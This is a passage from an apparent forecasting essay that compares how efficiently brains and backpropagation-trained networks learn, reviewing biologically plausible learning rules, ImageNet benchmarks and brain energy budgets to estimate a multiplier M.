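*Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, by Werfel, Xie and Seung, analyzes how this noise affects learning speed in a case that can be solved exactly. A single layer of linear units learns from random inputs to imitate another network of the same shape. A learner with a noisy estimate has to take small steps, because large ones would add error faster than they removed it. The paper derives the largest step size at which each method still learns, and its equations can be used to calculate how many examples each method needs, at its best step size, to reduce the average error to 37% of its starting value.

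| Method | Examples needed, with n inputs and m outputs | 20 inputs, 25 outputs | 10,000 inputs, 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | n + 2 | 22 | 1e4 |
| Node perturbation | (n + 2)(m + 2) | 594 | 1e8 |
| Weight perturbation | (n + 2)(nm + 2) | 11,044 | 1e12 |

For the small network, node perturbation is 27 times slower than the exact gradient and weight perturbation is 502 times slower. Werfel and colleagues simulated a network of this size, and the resulting curves matched the formulas. For the large network, node perturbation is about ten thousand times slower and weight perturbation about a hundred million times slower. At one example per second, it would take under three hours to train with exact gradients, three years with node perturbation and 32,000 years with weight perturbation.

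Changing the weights one at a time would not help. Each step could be much larger, but the learner would have to go through all the weights in turn, so the total time would grow with network size in the same way.

The slowdown is a worst case for several reasons. Werfel and colleagues assumed that every direction in input space matters equally. In most real tasks a few directions matter much more than the rest, so the effective number of dimensions is smaller. The slowdown also depends on the number of outputs. A network with 10,000 inputs and one output learns only three times more slowly by node perturbation than by exact gradients, although in a deeper network the hidden units also need noise, and each one adds to the slowdown. Finally, the slowdown applies only to learners that take large steps. When the steps are small enough for all three methods, the noise cancels out over many updates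 and all three learn at the same speed. If a brain has to learn in small steps for some other reason, such as protecting old memories, a noisy rule slows it less than the table indicates. The 2005 journal version of the paper notes that its slowdown factors depend on the inputs and the task.

Inoue cites work by Züge and colleagues, which found that weight perturbation did as well as or better than node perturbation on tasks that unfold over time. Node perturbation adds new noise at each moment, so a longer trial has more noise to disentangle, while weight perturbation keeps the same random change throughout.

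### Sending errors back through different connections

The remaining candidates give each neuron its own error signal instead of a shared score. They differ in how they avoid the need for copied weights and separate phases.

Feedback alignment keeps backpropagation's two passes but sends the errors back through connections with fixed random strengths. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) showed in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* that, surprisingly, this works. In the six-weight network, suppose the feedback connections to A and B have strengths of 1 and 0.5 instead of the correct 2 and −0.5. Step 3 then gives −2 for A and −1 for B, where the true values are −4 and 1. A's signal is too weak and B's has the wrong sign. Together, the six changes still point only about 37 degrees away from the true downhill direction, so a small step lowers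 the error.

The feedback also improves with training. When the output is too low, B's wrong signal raises B's activity, and the exact rule for output weights raises the weight from B. Over many examples, this tends to push that weight from −0.5 towards positive values, where the feedback would be right. The forward weights come to agree with the random feedback weights without being copied from them. Each example takes about as many operations as in backpropagation, but the network also needs a set of feedback connections about as numerous as the forward ones. The method still needs the two phases. Its main drawback is the poor early signals, and Quanta Magazine reports that deep networks need much more data as a result.

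In target propagation, the feedback connections carry desired activities instead of errors. It works like this:

1. Run the network forward, then set a target for the output that is closer to the right answer.
2. Pass the target to the layer below through feedback connections that have learned to reconstruct that layer's activity from the layer above. The result is a target for that layer.
3. Repeat down to the first layer.
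4. In each layer, change the incoming weights so as to bring its activity closer to its target.

Each synapse needs its own neuron's activity and target. Providing the targets requires a second network of feedback connections, which must also learn. Where a layer has fewer units than the one below it, the feedback can only approximately reconstruct the lower layer's activity. For instance, if two hidden units feed one output, many combinations of their activities produce an output of 3, but the feedback can return only one of them.

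Lillicrap, Santoro and their co-authors show that a related scheme would be exact if the feedback weights matched the forward ones and each layer were reconstructed perfectly. If the output then moved slightly towards its target, the small change in every earlier layer's activity would equal the derivative that backpropagation would have computed. A synapse could learn from the incoming activity and the change in the receiving neuron's activity, without a separate error signal. But a brain may lack the matching weights this requires.

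### Letting the network settle

Predictive coding gets an error to each neuron by letting the activity of the whole network settle. The theory also developed separately as an account of perception, in which each level of the brain predicts the activity of another and only the mismatches are passed on. Whittington and Bogacz describe a version in which every ordinary unit, called a value node, is paired with an error node that holds the difference between the value node's actual and predicted activity.

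1. Fix the inputs at their values and the outputs at the right answer.
2. Let the hidden units adjust. Each is pulled towards the activity that the inputs predict and towards the activity that would best explain the output.
3. When the network stops changing, adjust each weight by the product of the error on its receiving side and the activity on its sending side.

In the six-weight network, the inputs predict activities of 1 for A and 2 for B. With the output fixed at 3, A and B settle at about 1.76 and 1.81. The predictive coding errors are then 0.38 for the output, 0.76 for A and −0.19 for B. Backpropagation's errors, with their signs reversed, were 2, 4 and −1. The predictive coding errors are all smaller by a factor of 5.25, so the weights into A and B change in exactly the same proportions as in backpropagation.

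The changes to the output weights don't match backpropagation's, because the hidden activities have changed. The two output weights now change by nearly equal amounts, while backpropagation changes B's by twice as much as A's. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) explain in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* that this mismatch disappears if the learning rule uses the activities from an ordinary forward pass, so some theorists assume that it does.

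Predictive coding requires extra computation while the network settles. If the hidden units respond to each round of feedback with a step size of 0.1, this network takes seven rounds to cover 99% of the distance, and every round uses the output weights twice, once in each direction. The error nodes also add wiring, and Whittington and Bogacz know of no evidence in the neocortex for the one-to-one connections between value and error nodes that the model requires. Even after training, a signal has to pass through 2L − 1 synapses to cross L layers, compared with L − 1 in an ordinary network, which would slow an animal's reactions. However, predictive coding doesn't need a separate signal to mark the learning phase, because the errors fall to zero and the weights stop changing when no right answer holds the output in place.

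Equilibrium propagation settles twice but does without error nodes. It uses a network in which signals flow both ways.

1. Present the input and let the network settle. Each synapse registers the product of the activities at its two ends.
2. Nudge the output slightly towards the right answer and let the network settle again.
3. Strengthen each synapse if the product has risen and weaken it if the product has fallen.

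If two neurons have activities of 0.5 and 0.4 before the nudge and 0.5 and 0.45 after it, the product rises from 0.2 to 0.225, and the synapse between them strengthens in proportion to the difference of 0.025. When the nudge is small, these differences give the gradient. An older, related method, contrastive Hebbian learning, sets the output to the right answer itself. *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network* describes this method for networks whose feedback weights equal their forward weights, which brings back the copying problem. A synapse also needs a signal indicating which phase the network is in. Whittington and Bogacz suggest that a brain rhythm, such as hippocampal theta oscillations, could supply it.

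Newer models try to remove the awkward features one at a time. In one that Whittington and Bogacz review, a cortical pyramidal cell holds its error in its upper branches and its activity in the cell body. This model needs no separate error nodes, but nearby inhibitory cells must first learn to predict the feedback. Max and colleagues simulate separate groups of error cells and activity cells, with no one-to-one pairing, in a network that learns continuously without phases. As they weaken the influence of the error cells on the activity cells, the network's learning approaches backpropagation. The simulation doesn't show what the cortex does, but it makes it hard to argue that living cells couldn't compute good gradients.

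### The value of M under each rule

The brain's total of 1e24 FLOP already includes everything its neurons do, so a poor learning rule doesn't add to the total. It reduces what the brain learns for that amount. Imagine a machine identical to the brain except that it learns by backpropagation. If the brain's rule needs s times as many examples, the machine's M is roughly 1/s. (Perturbation takes two forward passes per example and backpropagation the equivalent of three, which raises M by half and makes no difference at this level of precision.)

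| If the brain were confined to | s | M |
|---|---|---|
| Weight perturbation, one score for 1e14 synapses | 1e14 | 1e-14 |
| Node perturbation, one score for 1e11 neurons | 1e11 | 1e-11 |
| Node perturbation, a separate score for every 1,000 neurons | 1e3 | 0.001 |
| Exact or nearly exact gradients | 1 | 1 |

These values of s extend the worst-case analysis far beyond the networks it has been checked on. The top two rows also cannot be right for the brain. At ten trials a second, a person would complete 1e10 trials in 32 years, which is too few to estimate even one gradient well when 1e11 neurons share a single score. Yet children learn to talk, so either the brain is not confined to these rules, or the problems it solves have so few effective dimensions that the slowdown is vastly smaller. Either way, the top rows are not a usable estimate of M.

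The third row is harder to dismiss. Ren and colleagues reduced the noise in node perturbation by dividing a network into small groups, each with its own measure of error, so that the noise depends on the size of the group. A brain could do something similar if each local circuit had its own objective, such as predicting its next input. Machines would still have a large advantage. Improving on a local objective also may not improve the overall one, and the calculation of s doesn't include this loss.

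Direct evidence now suggests that the brain uses more specific signals than a shared score. In a March 2026 article, MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences describes an experiment in which Mark Harnett's laboratory connected eight to ten neurons in each mouse's cortex to a display and rewarded the mouse for activating some of them while keeping the others quiet. As the mice learned to do this, within a week, the two groups of neurons received opposite signals in their dendrites. When the researchers blocked those signals, the mice failed to learn. A single score broadcast to every cell would not produce opposite signals. But the display read these neurons directly, which made them the equivalent of an output layer. The experiment does not show how accurately the brain gets the right signal to neurons many steps further back, which is the hard part of credit assignment.

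If the brain does approximate gradients well, most of the argument for a low M disappears, leaving only the computation needed to get them. Pieter Roelfsema of the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience told Quanta Magazine that his rule, which combines a dopamine-like score with feedback from attention, is only two to three times slower than backpropagation. This would put M between about 0.3 and 0.5. Settling could take more computation. If each example took a hundred rounds of signals in both directions, the brain would do the equivalent of 200 forward passes, compared with three for backpropagation, and M would be 0.015. Beren Millidge, who has worked on predictive coding's relation to backpropagation, gave a hundred rounds as an example of what an animal would not have time for with a tiger leaping at it. The firing rates behind the 1e15 FLOP/s figure are also evidence against that many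 rounds, since they allow the average synapse only one spike every one to ten seconds.

The absence of backpropagation in the brain could even be a reason to raise M. *Brains and backprop*, a forum post on AI timelines, argues that if evolution could have produced backpropagation and settled on something else, the alternative is probably better, and machine learning is missing an important idea. One commenter replies that backpropagation is only one way of computing gradients, and that what matters is whether the brain follows gradients at all. Lillicrap and his co-authors think it probably does. In a passage quoted by Yuan (2020), in *New Hinton Nature Paper Revisits Backpropagation, Offers Insights for Understanding Learning*, they argue that gradients are so useful for learning that evolution would have favoured getting as close to them as possible. Anyone who lowers M because machines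 have exact gradients therefore assumes that evolution could not produce backpropagation and that it found only a poor substitute. The results from Harnett's mice are some evidence against the second assumption.

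## Test whether local learning rules really learn more slowly

Researchers can test a learning rule by training the same network twice, once with that rule and once with backpropagation. The useful result for M is s, the number of examples the rule needs for each one backpropagation needs. Published tests rarely report s, so a forecaster has to work it out from what they usually do report, which is the error each version reached after the same number of passes through the data, and sometimes the running time.

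### The failure on ImageNet in 2018

Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) ran the first large test, in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*. They compared backpropagation with target propagation and with feedback alignment, which uses fixed random feedback. They tested each on images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten categories) and ImageNet (more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories). In their ImageNet network, each unit had its own weights for the small patch of the layer below that it was connected to. Engineers usually make units at every position share one set of weights, which produces a convolutional network, but there is no evidence that neurons can copy weights from each other in this way.

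The gaps were small on the easier datasets. One version of target propagation roughly matched backpropagation on CIFAR-10 in a network where every unit connected to every unit in the next layer. The alternatives did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet. The ImageNet network had seven patch-based layers and an output layer, with about 260 million weights by the layer sizes the paper lists. Within 500 passes through the data, backpropagation reached a top-guess error rate of 71.4% on test images, compared with 93.1% for feedback alignment and 98.3% for the best version of target propagation. Random guessing would give 99.9%.

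Bartunov and colleagues had tried to be fair to the alternatives by picking network designs that suited target propagation and tuning each rule's settings separately. But the initial weights, optimisers and layer designs in common use were developed over years of work on backpropagation, and the group thought it premature to conclude that target propagation could never manage ImageNet. Four months later, *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) disputed their negative results.

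It is hard to estimate s from a failure like this, because a rule that stalls at 98% may never reach 71%, however many examples it sees. Taken at face value, that would make s infinite and M zero. But people learn to recognise photographs, and Bartunov and colleagues stress that people also learn complex tasks that have little to do with their evolution, which suggests a powerful general method of learning. The failure is therefore better evidence that the brain doesn't use these rules in this form than that the brain learns badly.

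### Predictive coding reaches ImageNet

For years the two settling rules, predictive coding and equilibrium propagation, worked only in small or shallow networks. In *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025), Qi, Forasassi and colleagues found that standard predictive coding performed almost as well as backpropagation in shallow networks but badly in deeper ones. The error signal weakens as it passes down through the layers, and it can become too small for the computer to represent. After they made several changes to how the networks settle and update their weights, their ten-layer networks matched backpropagation. The lowest predictive coding error on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 small images in 200 categories, fell from 58.9% in 2024 to 44.7% in 2025.

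Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, then reached full-size ImageNet. They combined the two methods, training a predictive coding network but nudging its output slightly towards the right answer instead of fixing it there. Nudging made little difference on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 categories, and a large one on a shrunken ImageNet. They believe theirs is the first demonstration of either method at this scale. (Earlier recurrent versions of predictive coding had produced weaker ImageNet results, according to *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2025).)

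| Rule | Images | Network | Error | Backpropagation, same network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target propagation, best version (2018) | ImageNet | 7 patch-based layers plus output | 98.3% | 71.4% |
| Feedback alignment (2018) | ImageNet | 7 patch-based layers plus output | 93.1% | 71.4% |
| Equilibrium propagation (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 5 layers, convolutional | 7.8% | 8.0% |
| Equilibrium propagation (2026) | CIFAR-100 | 5 layers, convolutional | 30.1% | 30.1% |
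| Equilibrium propagation (2026) | ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels | 5 layers, convolutional | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| Equilibrium propagation (2026) | ImageNet | 10 layers, convolutional | 33.8% | 32.4% |

On the shrunken ImageNet, switching learning rules changed the error rate by 0.2 percentage points. Training with cross-entropy, a standard measure of error for classification, instead of squared differences changed the error rate by almost 11 points under either rule. An effect that large makes it risky to blame the 2018 scores on the learning rules alone.

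The 2026 network also shares weights across positions and sends feedback through exact copies of its forward weights, both of which Bartunov and colleagues had ruled out. The copying leaves the weight transport problem unsolved. Kerjan and colleagues showed that a settling network can produce good gradients at scale if the feedback is accurate, but not that a brain could supply such accurate feedback. The method that scored 93.1%, feedback alignment, does not use copied weights.

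Both ImageNet runs made 50 passes through the data, so the difference in final error gives a rough value of s. Equilibrium propagation left the right label out of its top five guesses for 13.23% of images, compared with 12.20% for backpropagation, which is about 8% more errors. If error falls with the square root or cube root of the number of examples, backpropagation's lead is equivalent to training on 18% to 28% more examples. A version of equilibrium propagation that uses less computation had an error of 14.02%, which makes backpropagation's lead over it equivalent to 32% to 52% more examples. On these assumptions, s is between about 1.2 and 1.5.

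### The computation that settling takes

The ImageNet run took 36 hours with backpropagation on one A100 graphics card. With equilibrium propagation it took 18 days on the same type of card, 12 times as long, and with the version that needs less computation it took 10 days.

Settling accounts for nearly all of the difference. After an ordinary forward pass, the network settled for ten rounds with its output nudged towards the right answer and for another ten with its output nudged away from it. If each round uses every weight once in each direction, and computing the weight changes takes one more pass for each settled state, an image takes 1 + 40 + 2 = 43 passes, compared with three for backpropagation. The faster version nudges the output only once, in a random direction, and takes 1 + 20 + 1 = 22 passes. By this count, the two versions need about 14 and 7 times as much arithmetic as backpropagation,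 which is close to the measured 12 and 6.7 times as long.

Deeper networks would take longer still. Kerjan and colleagues found that the best number of rounds was about equal to the number of layers, because the signal has to travel from the output back to the input. Equilibrium propagation saved neither examples nor FLOP. A settling rule could still save computation on a machine if it needed far fewer examples, and some researchers think predictive coding needs fewer.

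### Settling before learning

*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) proposes that settling is useful in itself. The paper describes "prospective configuration", in which a network first finds the activity it should have after learning, then changes its weights to make that activity permanent. In the paper's experiments, this approach did better when data were scarce, when examples arrived one at a time, or when one task followed another. Animals learn under all of these conditions, but the experiments mostly used small networks.

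*Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz, 2026) explains where the advantage comes from. Several outputs may depend on the same hidden unit, so correcting one of them can disturb another that was right. The paper's smallest example has one input, one hidden unit and two outputs, and every weight is 1. An input of 1 makes both outputs 1, and the targets are −1 and 1, so only the first output is wrong. The paper's equations imply that a small backpropagation step moves the correct output half as far as the wrong one. In predictive coding, the hidden unit first settles at 1/3, and the step then moves the correct output only 0.4 times as far as the wrong one. If the output weights also learn three times as fast as the weight into the hidden unit, the correct output doesn't move at all.

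They derive the general result for linear networks, whose units only add up their inputs. Let r be the output error, and let Gₗ be the matrix of all the weights between layer l and the output, multiplied by its own transpose. After a small update, the outputs move by

$$\text{backpropagation: } \sum_l a_l\, G_l\, r \qquad\qquad \text{predictive coding: } \sum_l b_l\, G_l\, S^{-1} r, \quad S=\sum_l G_l$$

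where aₗ and bₗ are numbers that depend on the activity in the layer below. Each Gₗ bends the movement away from the direction of r. In predictive coding, if bₗ is the same for every layer, the sum of the Gₗ cancels S⁻¹ and the outputs head straight for their targets. Backpropagation has no such correction. It suffers most in deep networks, in networks with narrow layers, and in networks whose earlier training has strengthened some directions much more than others.

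Oliviers and colleagues tested this by training networks with 20 units per layer to imitate a random linear mapping, using the best learning rate they could find for each rule. Predictive coding needed fewer examples, and the difference was clearest with eight hidden layers and initial weights chosen to keep activity steady from layer to layer. It also did better in a nonlinear network that compressed and reconstructed images of digits.

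They counted examples but not the computation the networks needed to settle. This makes little difference for the linear networks, because a formula gives the settled state directly. By a rough count, using the formula takes about one and a half times the arithmetic of backpropagation in a network of this size, so predictive coding would also save computation if it needed fewer than two-thirds as many examples. But a linear network with eight hidden layers can't compute anything that a single linear layer couldn't.

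Nonlinear networks have no such formula. The paper's general procedure for them takes 10,000 settling steps per update, equivalent to about 20,000 passes. To learn as much as backpropagation per unit of computation, predictive coding would then have to learn from nearly 7,000 times fewer examples. Even with the ten rounds used in the less compute-intensive ImageNet run, it would need seven times fewer.

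The comparison may also overstate the advantage of predictive coding, because it was made against plain gradient descent. Natural-gradient methods also move the outputs straight towards their targets, and machine learning researchers have studied them for decades. Developers of large models normally use optimisers such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight and may already capture some of the same benefit. If the brain does gain something from settling, engineers could look for a way to get the same benefit with less computation.

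### When a predicted gradient beats an exact one

Backpropagation computes the exact gradient of the error on the current examples. But those examples may be noisy, and the goal is to follow the average gradient over all the examples the network could meet. Synthetic gradients are meant to estimate this average. Each unit learns to predict, from its own inputs, the error signal it usually receives, and passes the prediction back to earlier layers, either in place of the real signal or mixed with it.

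Zhang, Tang and Koyejo (2026) prove in *Is Backpropagation Optimal?* that an ideal predictor estimates the gradient more accurately than backpropagation does from the same examples if two conditions hold. First, the feedback must be uncertain, whether because of noisy rewards, randomness inside the network, or sparse connections that hide part of the network's state from each unit. Second, each unit's inputs must contain enough information to predict its average gradient. Without the uncertainty, backpropagation is already the best of all estimators that are correct on average. According to Zhang and colleagues, this explains why synthetic gradients looked poor in earlier tests, which mostly used clean data and fully connected networks.

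The advantage can be arbitrarily large. In one construction, an expert unit receives k out of d yes-or-no features as input. With d = 12 and k = 2, there are 4,096 possible states, but only four different input patterns for the expert. Backpropagation averages the noise separately for each state, while the expert pools the 1,024 states that share the same pattern. The variance of the expert's estimate is therefore smaller by a factor of 2 to the power d − k, which is 1,024 here.

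The gains were much smaller when the units had to learn their predictors in a less artificial task. Zhang and colleagues trained a sparse five-layer network to name handwritten digits from rewards alone, and flipped 40% of the rewards. After 1,000 updates, the network was right 60% of the time with synthetic gradients and 52% with backpropagation. By interpolation between their measurements, the network needed about a quarter fewer examples with synthetic gradients than with backpropagation to reach 52%, and about a third fewer to reach 36%.

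Each predictor has about as many weights as the unit it predicts for. Running and training the predictors adds roughly two passes to backpropagation's three, so each example takes about 1.7 times as much computation. With these savings, the synthetic version still used 10% to 30% more FLOP overall. The comparison used the learning rate that worked best for backpropagation. The synthetic version worked best at a rate five times higher, and at a higher rate it might need the same FLOP as backpropagation or less.

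The same experiment gives a reason to doubt the most extreme slowdowns that theory predicts for noisy rules. By the end of training, the synthetic gradients had one-eighteenth the mean squared error of the gradients from backpropagation, yet the network needed only a quarter fewer examples. Noise may therefore slow learning less than those predictions imply, at least when the learner averages over many examples before each update.

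Zhang and colleagues also found an advantage in maze navigation, mainly when the network saw few trials per update, and in a small, 17-million-parameter language model. For the language model, they replaced 80% of the correct next words with random ones, so the result is weak evidence about training on ordinary text. A brain seems to meet the uncertainty condition easily, since its rewards are unreliable and each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. Nobody has measured whether a neuron's inputs are enough to predict its average error signal.

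### Teaching signals in the cortex

Lillicrap, Santoro and their co-authors suggested in 2020 that feedback connections in the cortex change the activity of earlier areas, and that the resulting differences in activity serve as the error signal. Target propagation, predictive coding and equilibrium propagation all work this way, whereas backpropagation computes errors without changing the network's activity. Max and colleagues note that learning signals strongly influence neural activity in living animals, which fits the 2020 proposal. When they strengthen the feedback in their model of cortical circuits, the network learns from targets instead of approximating backpropagation.

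The most direct evidence is still the opposite signals that Mark Harnett's laboratory found in the dendrites of two groups of mouse neurons. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* that the two groups were intermixed in layer 5 of the cortex, so any chemical released there would have reached both.

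Opposite signals in neighbouring cells are therefore evidence even against the idea that each neighbourhood of about 1,000 neurons shares one score, which would put M near 0.001. They are weaker evidence that the brain follows accurate gradients, because feedback alignment also gives every unit its own signal and still failed on ImageNet. To estimate s, experimenters would need to record neurons several steps from the output and compare the signals they receive with those that would reduce the animal's error fastest.

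### A range for the learning rule alone

A learning rule's poor performance on graphics processors doesn't show how much computation it would need in the brain. In the 2026 ImageNet result, equilibrium propagation took 12 times as long as backpropagation because the chip had to imitate a settling network by recomputing every connection in every round. In a brain, activity settles as currents flow between connected cells, and the lifetime anchor already allows for the spikes this involves. The factor of 12 is therefore not a reason to set M to 1/12, even if the brain uses a similar rule.

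Settling reduces what the brain learns from that total only if it uses spikes or time that could have gone to another example. A hundred rounds of spikes would do so, but a hundred simulated updates to slowly changing voltages needn't correspond to any extra spikes. A simulation's running time also depends heavily on the program. Kerjan and colleagues cite a reformulation of predictive coding by Goemaere and co-workers that solves an equivalent problem more than 100 times faster on a computer, but that speedup isn't evidence that brains are 100 times more efficient.

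The number of examples is the better guide. If the brain's rule works about as well as equilibrium propagation did on ImageNet, s is 1.2 to 1.5 and M is roughly 0.7 to 0.8. Less accurate feedback would lower M, and Roelfsema's estimate for his own rule implied 0.3 to 0.5. M could be even lower, because the successful ImageNet run relied on shared weights and copied feedback that a brain probably lacks, so 0.1 is a sensible lower limit. If settling or predicted gradients let the brain learn from fewer examples than backpropagation needs, M would be above 1. The savings in the noisy digit task correspond to an M of 1.3 to 1.5, and an upper limit of 3 allows for larger gains in deep networks and with scarce data.

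A reasonable range for this factor alone is therefore 0.1 to 3, with a central value of about 0.5. The limits are judgements, since no experiment has measured s for a brain. The central value would lower a multiplier built up from general arguments, as Cotra's thousand largely was, and bring the forecast date forward by about six months at the growth rate she assumed, or by three to four months at the measured rate. A multiplier calculated from a real training run needs no such adjustment because it already includes the effect of backpropagation.

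## Account for energy limits, noise and slow neurons

A brain runs on about 20 watts. Its synapses often fail to pass a signal on, and its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. Chips don't have these limits, but the limits alone don't show that M is well below 1, because M measures learning per operation. A shortage of energy or time lowers M only if it makes the brain learn less from each operation. A shortage of energy may even raise M, because an animal that can perform few operations has to use them well.

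Engineers can copy a design that works within a limit even if the limit doesn't apply to them, so no constraint on brains can raise the lowest attainable M above 1. But a constraint can keep M above 1 for existing machines if it led evolution to efficiencies that engineers haven't yet matched.

### Where the 20 watts go

Only about half of the brain's energy goes directly on processing information, according to *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* (Engl, Jolivet and colleagues, 2016). In slices of young rat brain, the team found that cells used much of the rest to renew their internal scaffolding and make fats.

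*An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) estimated how much energy signalling uses in rodents. Most of it goes to pumping ions back across cell membranes after each signal. The paper attributed 47% of the energy to spikes, 34% to the effects of spikes on receiving cells, and 13% to keeping cells charged at rest. The figure for spikes was too high because it relied on a measurement from the squid giant axon, where four times the minimum amount of sodium enters during a spike. In the main cells of the mammalian cortex, only 24% more than the minimum enters. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) therefore cut the share for spikes to 21% and raised the share for receiving cells to 50%.

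*Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) assigns 0.1 watts of the human brain's power budget to computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts to long-distance communication. Chips also use more energy to move data than to compute. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites about 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers and 64,000 times as much for fetching them from memory. FLOP counts leave out communication in both brains and chips, so shorter wiring saves energy without changing M.

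Two systems can use very different amounts of energy to perform the same number of operations. At 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, a brain gets 5e13 FLOP from each joule. A chip that gets 1e12 would use 50 times as much energy as a brain to perform the 1e24 FLOP of the lifetime anchor, but M would still be exactly 1 if the result were as capable as an adult. In *More than MACs*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) counts one operation for each spike at each synapse, which gives the brain 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in his comparison fell below that range, though some low-precision ones reached the bottom of it. Language models serving many users at once already use less energy per word than the 6 joules a brain uses in the time it takes to speak one.

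### Expensive spikes favour a sparse code

In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) scaled the rodent energy budget up to human neurons and estimated that the cortex has enough energy for an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. If a strong signal means ten spikes in a fifth of a second, only one neuron in 312 can send one at any moment. At an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second, the cortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Lennie used the squid figure, and correcting it raises the estimate from 0.16 to roughly 0.23. His own estimate under deliberately generous assumptions was 0.94.

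All these rates fall within the 0.1 to 1 spikes per second that Carlsmith used, so the lifetime anchor already reflects the energy limit, and lowering it again for energy would count that limit twice. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) describes an older energy calculation by Ralph Merkle that allowed about 2e15 operations a second, which is some independent support for the 1e15 figure.

Suppose energy were free and the same neurons fired ten times a second. The FLOP count for their synapses would rise about sixtyfold. The brain would become more compute-efficient only if it then learned more than sixty times as much, and a calculation that Lennie takes from earlier work by Levy and Baxter suggests that it wouldn't. Treat a neuron as either active or silent in each short interval, with probability p of being active. Let silence cost one unit of energy and activity 100, which is close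 to Lennie's estimate. The neuron sends the most information for its energy when p maximises

$$\frac{H(p)}{1+99p}, \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The best value of p, the fraction of intervals in which a neuron is active, is about 3%. A neuron that is active half the time sends one bit per interval, or two bits per active interval. At 3%, it sends only 0.21 bits per interval but more than six per active interval. Since the brain's FLOP count is proportional to its number of spikes, a neuron active 3% of the time sends about three times as much information per FLOP as one active half the time.

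That would raise M as much as threefold for a machine whose units are all active all the time. In a forecast built from general arguments, it would delay the date by about ten months at the growth rate Cotra assumed, or by five or six months at the measured rate. The gain could be smaller because part of Carlsmith's budget covers working out when each neuron fires, and that part doesn't shrink when neurons fire less. Carrying information also isn't the same as learning. Two random patterns that each use 3% of the neurons have few in common, so learning about one does little to disturb or help learning about the other.

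### The cost of changing a synapse

Learning takes energy too. Li and van Rossum (2020), in *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity*, describe an experiment in which fruit flies that had formed a long-term memory died about 20% sooner than other flies when starved.

To see how the cost grows, they trained a perceptron, a single artificial neuron that sorts patterns into two classes, and charged it for every change in a weight in proportion to the size of the change. The weights wander, because a correction for one pattern partly undoes the correction for another. Compared with moving every weight straight to its final value, a perceptron with N synapses learning P patterns uses more energy by a factor of

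$$\frac{\sqrt{\pi P}}{2-P/N}$$

With 1,000 synapses and 1,000 patterns, the factor is 56. With 1,900 patterns, near the neuron's storage limit, the energy was about 900 times the minimum. A network learning handwritten digits by backpropagation used at least 20 times the minimum.

A brain could avoid most of this waste by holding synaptic changes in a temporary form that uses little energy and making them permanent only when they have grown large enough. Opposite changes then cancel before the cell uses energy to make them permanent. Li and van Rossum call this synaptic caching, and under ideal conditions it saved 80% of the energy in a simulated network of spiking neurons. *Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning* compares synaptic caching to training a network in batches.

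Caching needn't waste examples, but temporary changes fade, and in some of the simulations the network saved the most energy by taking longer to learn. A brain that did this would learn less from each operation, which would lower M. Nobody has measured how much learning real brains give up to save energy. Reward, novelty and punishment all affect which changes become permanent, so the lessons lost may mostly be ones the brain doesn't need.

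### When noise costs examples and when it helps

Lennie assumes that a synapse fails to transmit half the time. These failures matter less when more synapses contribute to the result. If n spikes arrive and each has an even chance of getting through, the total varies by about 1/√n of its average. To measure the strength of one synapse to within 10%, a brain would need about 100 trials. But Levy and Calvert estimate that it takes 2,000 to 2,500 successful transmissions to make a neuron fire. If 4,000 spikes arrive and about half get through, the total varies by only 1.6%. Because the neuron averages over all these synapses at once, the brain doesn't have to repeat an experience to average out the noise.

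Failed transmissions also add noise to learning. Suppose a synapse transmits only half the time, can change only when it transmits, and changes twice as much to compensate. The average change is the same, but the average squared change doubles. At worst, the brain would have to take steps half as large and see twice as many examples, which would put M at 0.5. But if the brain's FLOP count leaves out failed transmissions because they do no work, the count also halves and the two effects cancel. Noise is far more damaging when each synapse's effect has to be estimated from a shared score, as in perturbation learning.

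Engineers sometimes add noise on purpose. In a method called dropout, they switch off random units during training so that the network can't depend on a coincidence involving a few of them. Dropout is a form of regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising accidents in its data. Regularisation helps most when a network has many parameters and few examples. This describes a child's brain better than a large language model, and developers often omit dropout when a model sees most of its text only once.

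Random firing may also record uncertainty, and Olin-Ammentorp cites theoretical work along these lines. If a shape in the dark is 70% likely to be a dog, the cells that represent a dog could be active 70% of the time. Their activity would then reflect both possibilities in the right proportions. A computer can store 0.7 as a single number, whereas estimating it from random activity to within five percentage points takes about 84 independent samples. Recording uncertainty this way benefits the brain only if it needs the samples anyway, for instance to try out several interpretations before acting.

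Synapses also seem to store very little information. Olin-Ammentorp reports an estimate of 4.7 bits each, or about 26 distinguishable strengths. Trained networks can run with 4-bit weights, but learning needs more precision, because a correction smaller than the gap between two strengths would be lost. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay by Jacob Cannell, puts the precision needed for learning at 5 to 8 bits.

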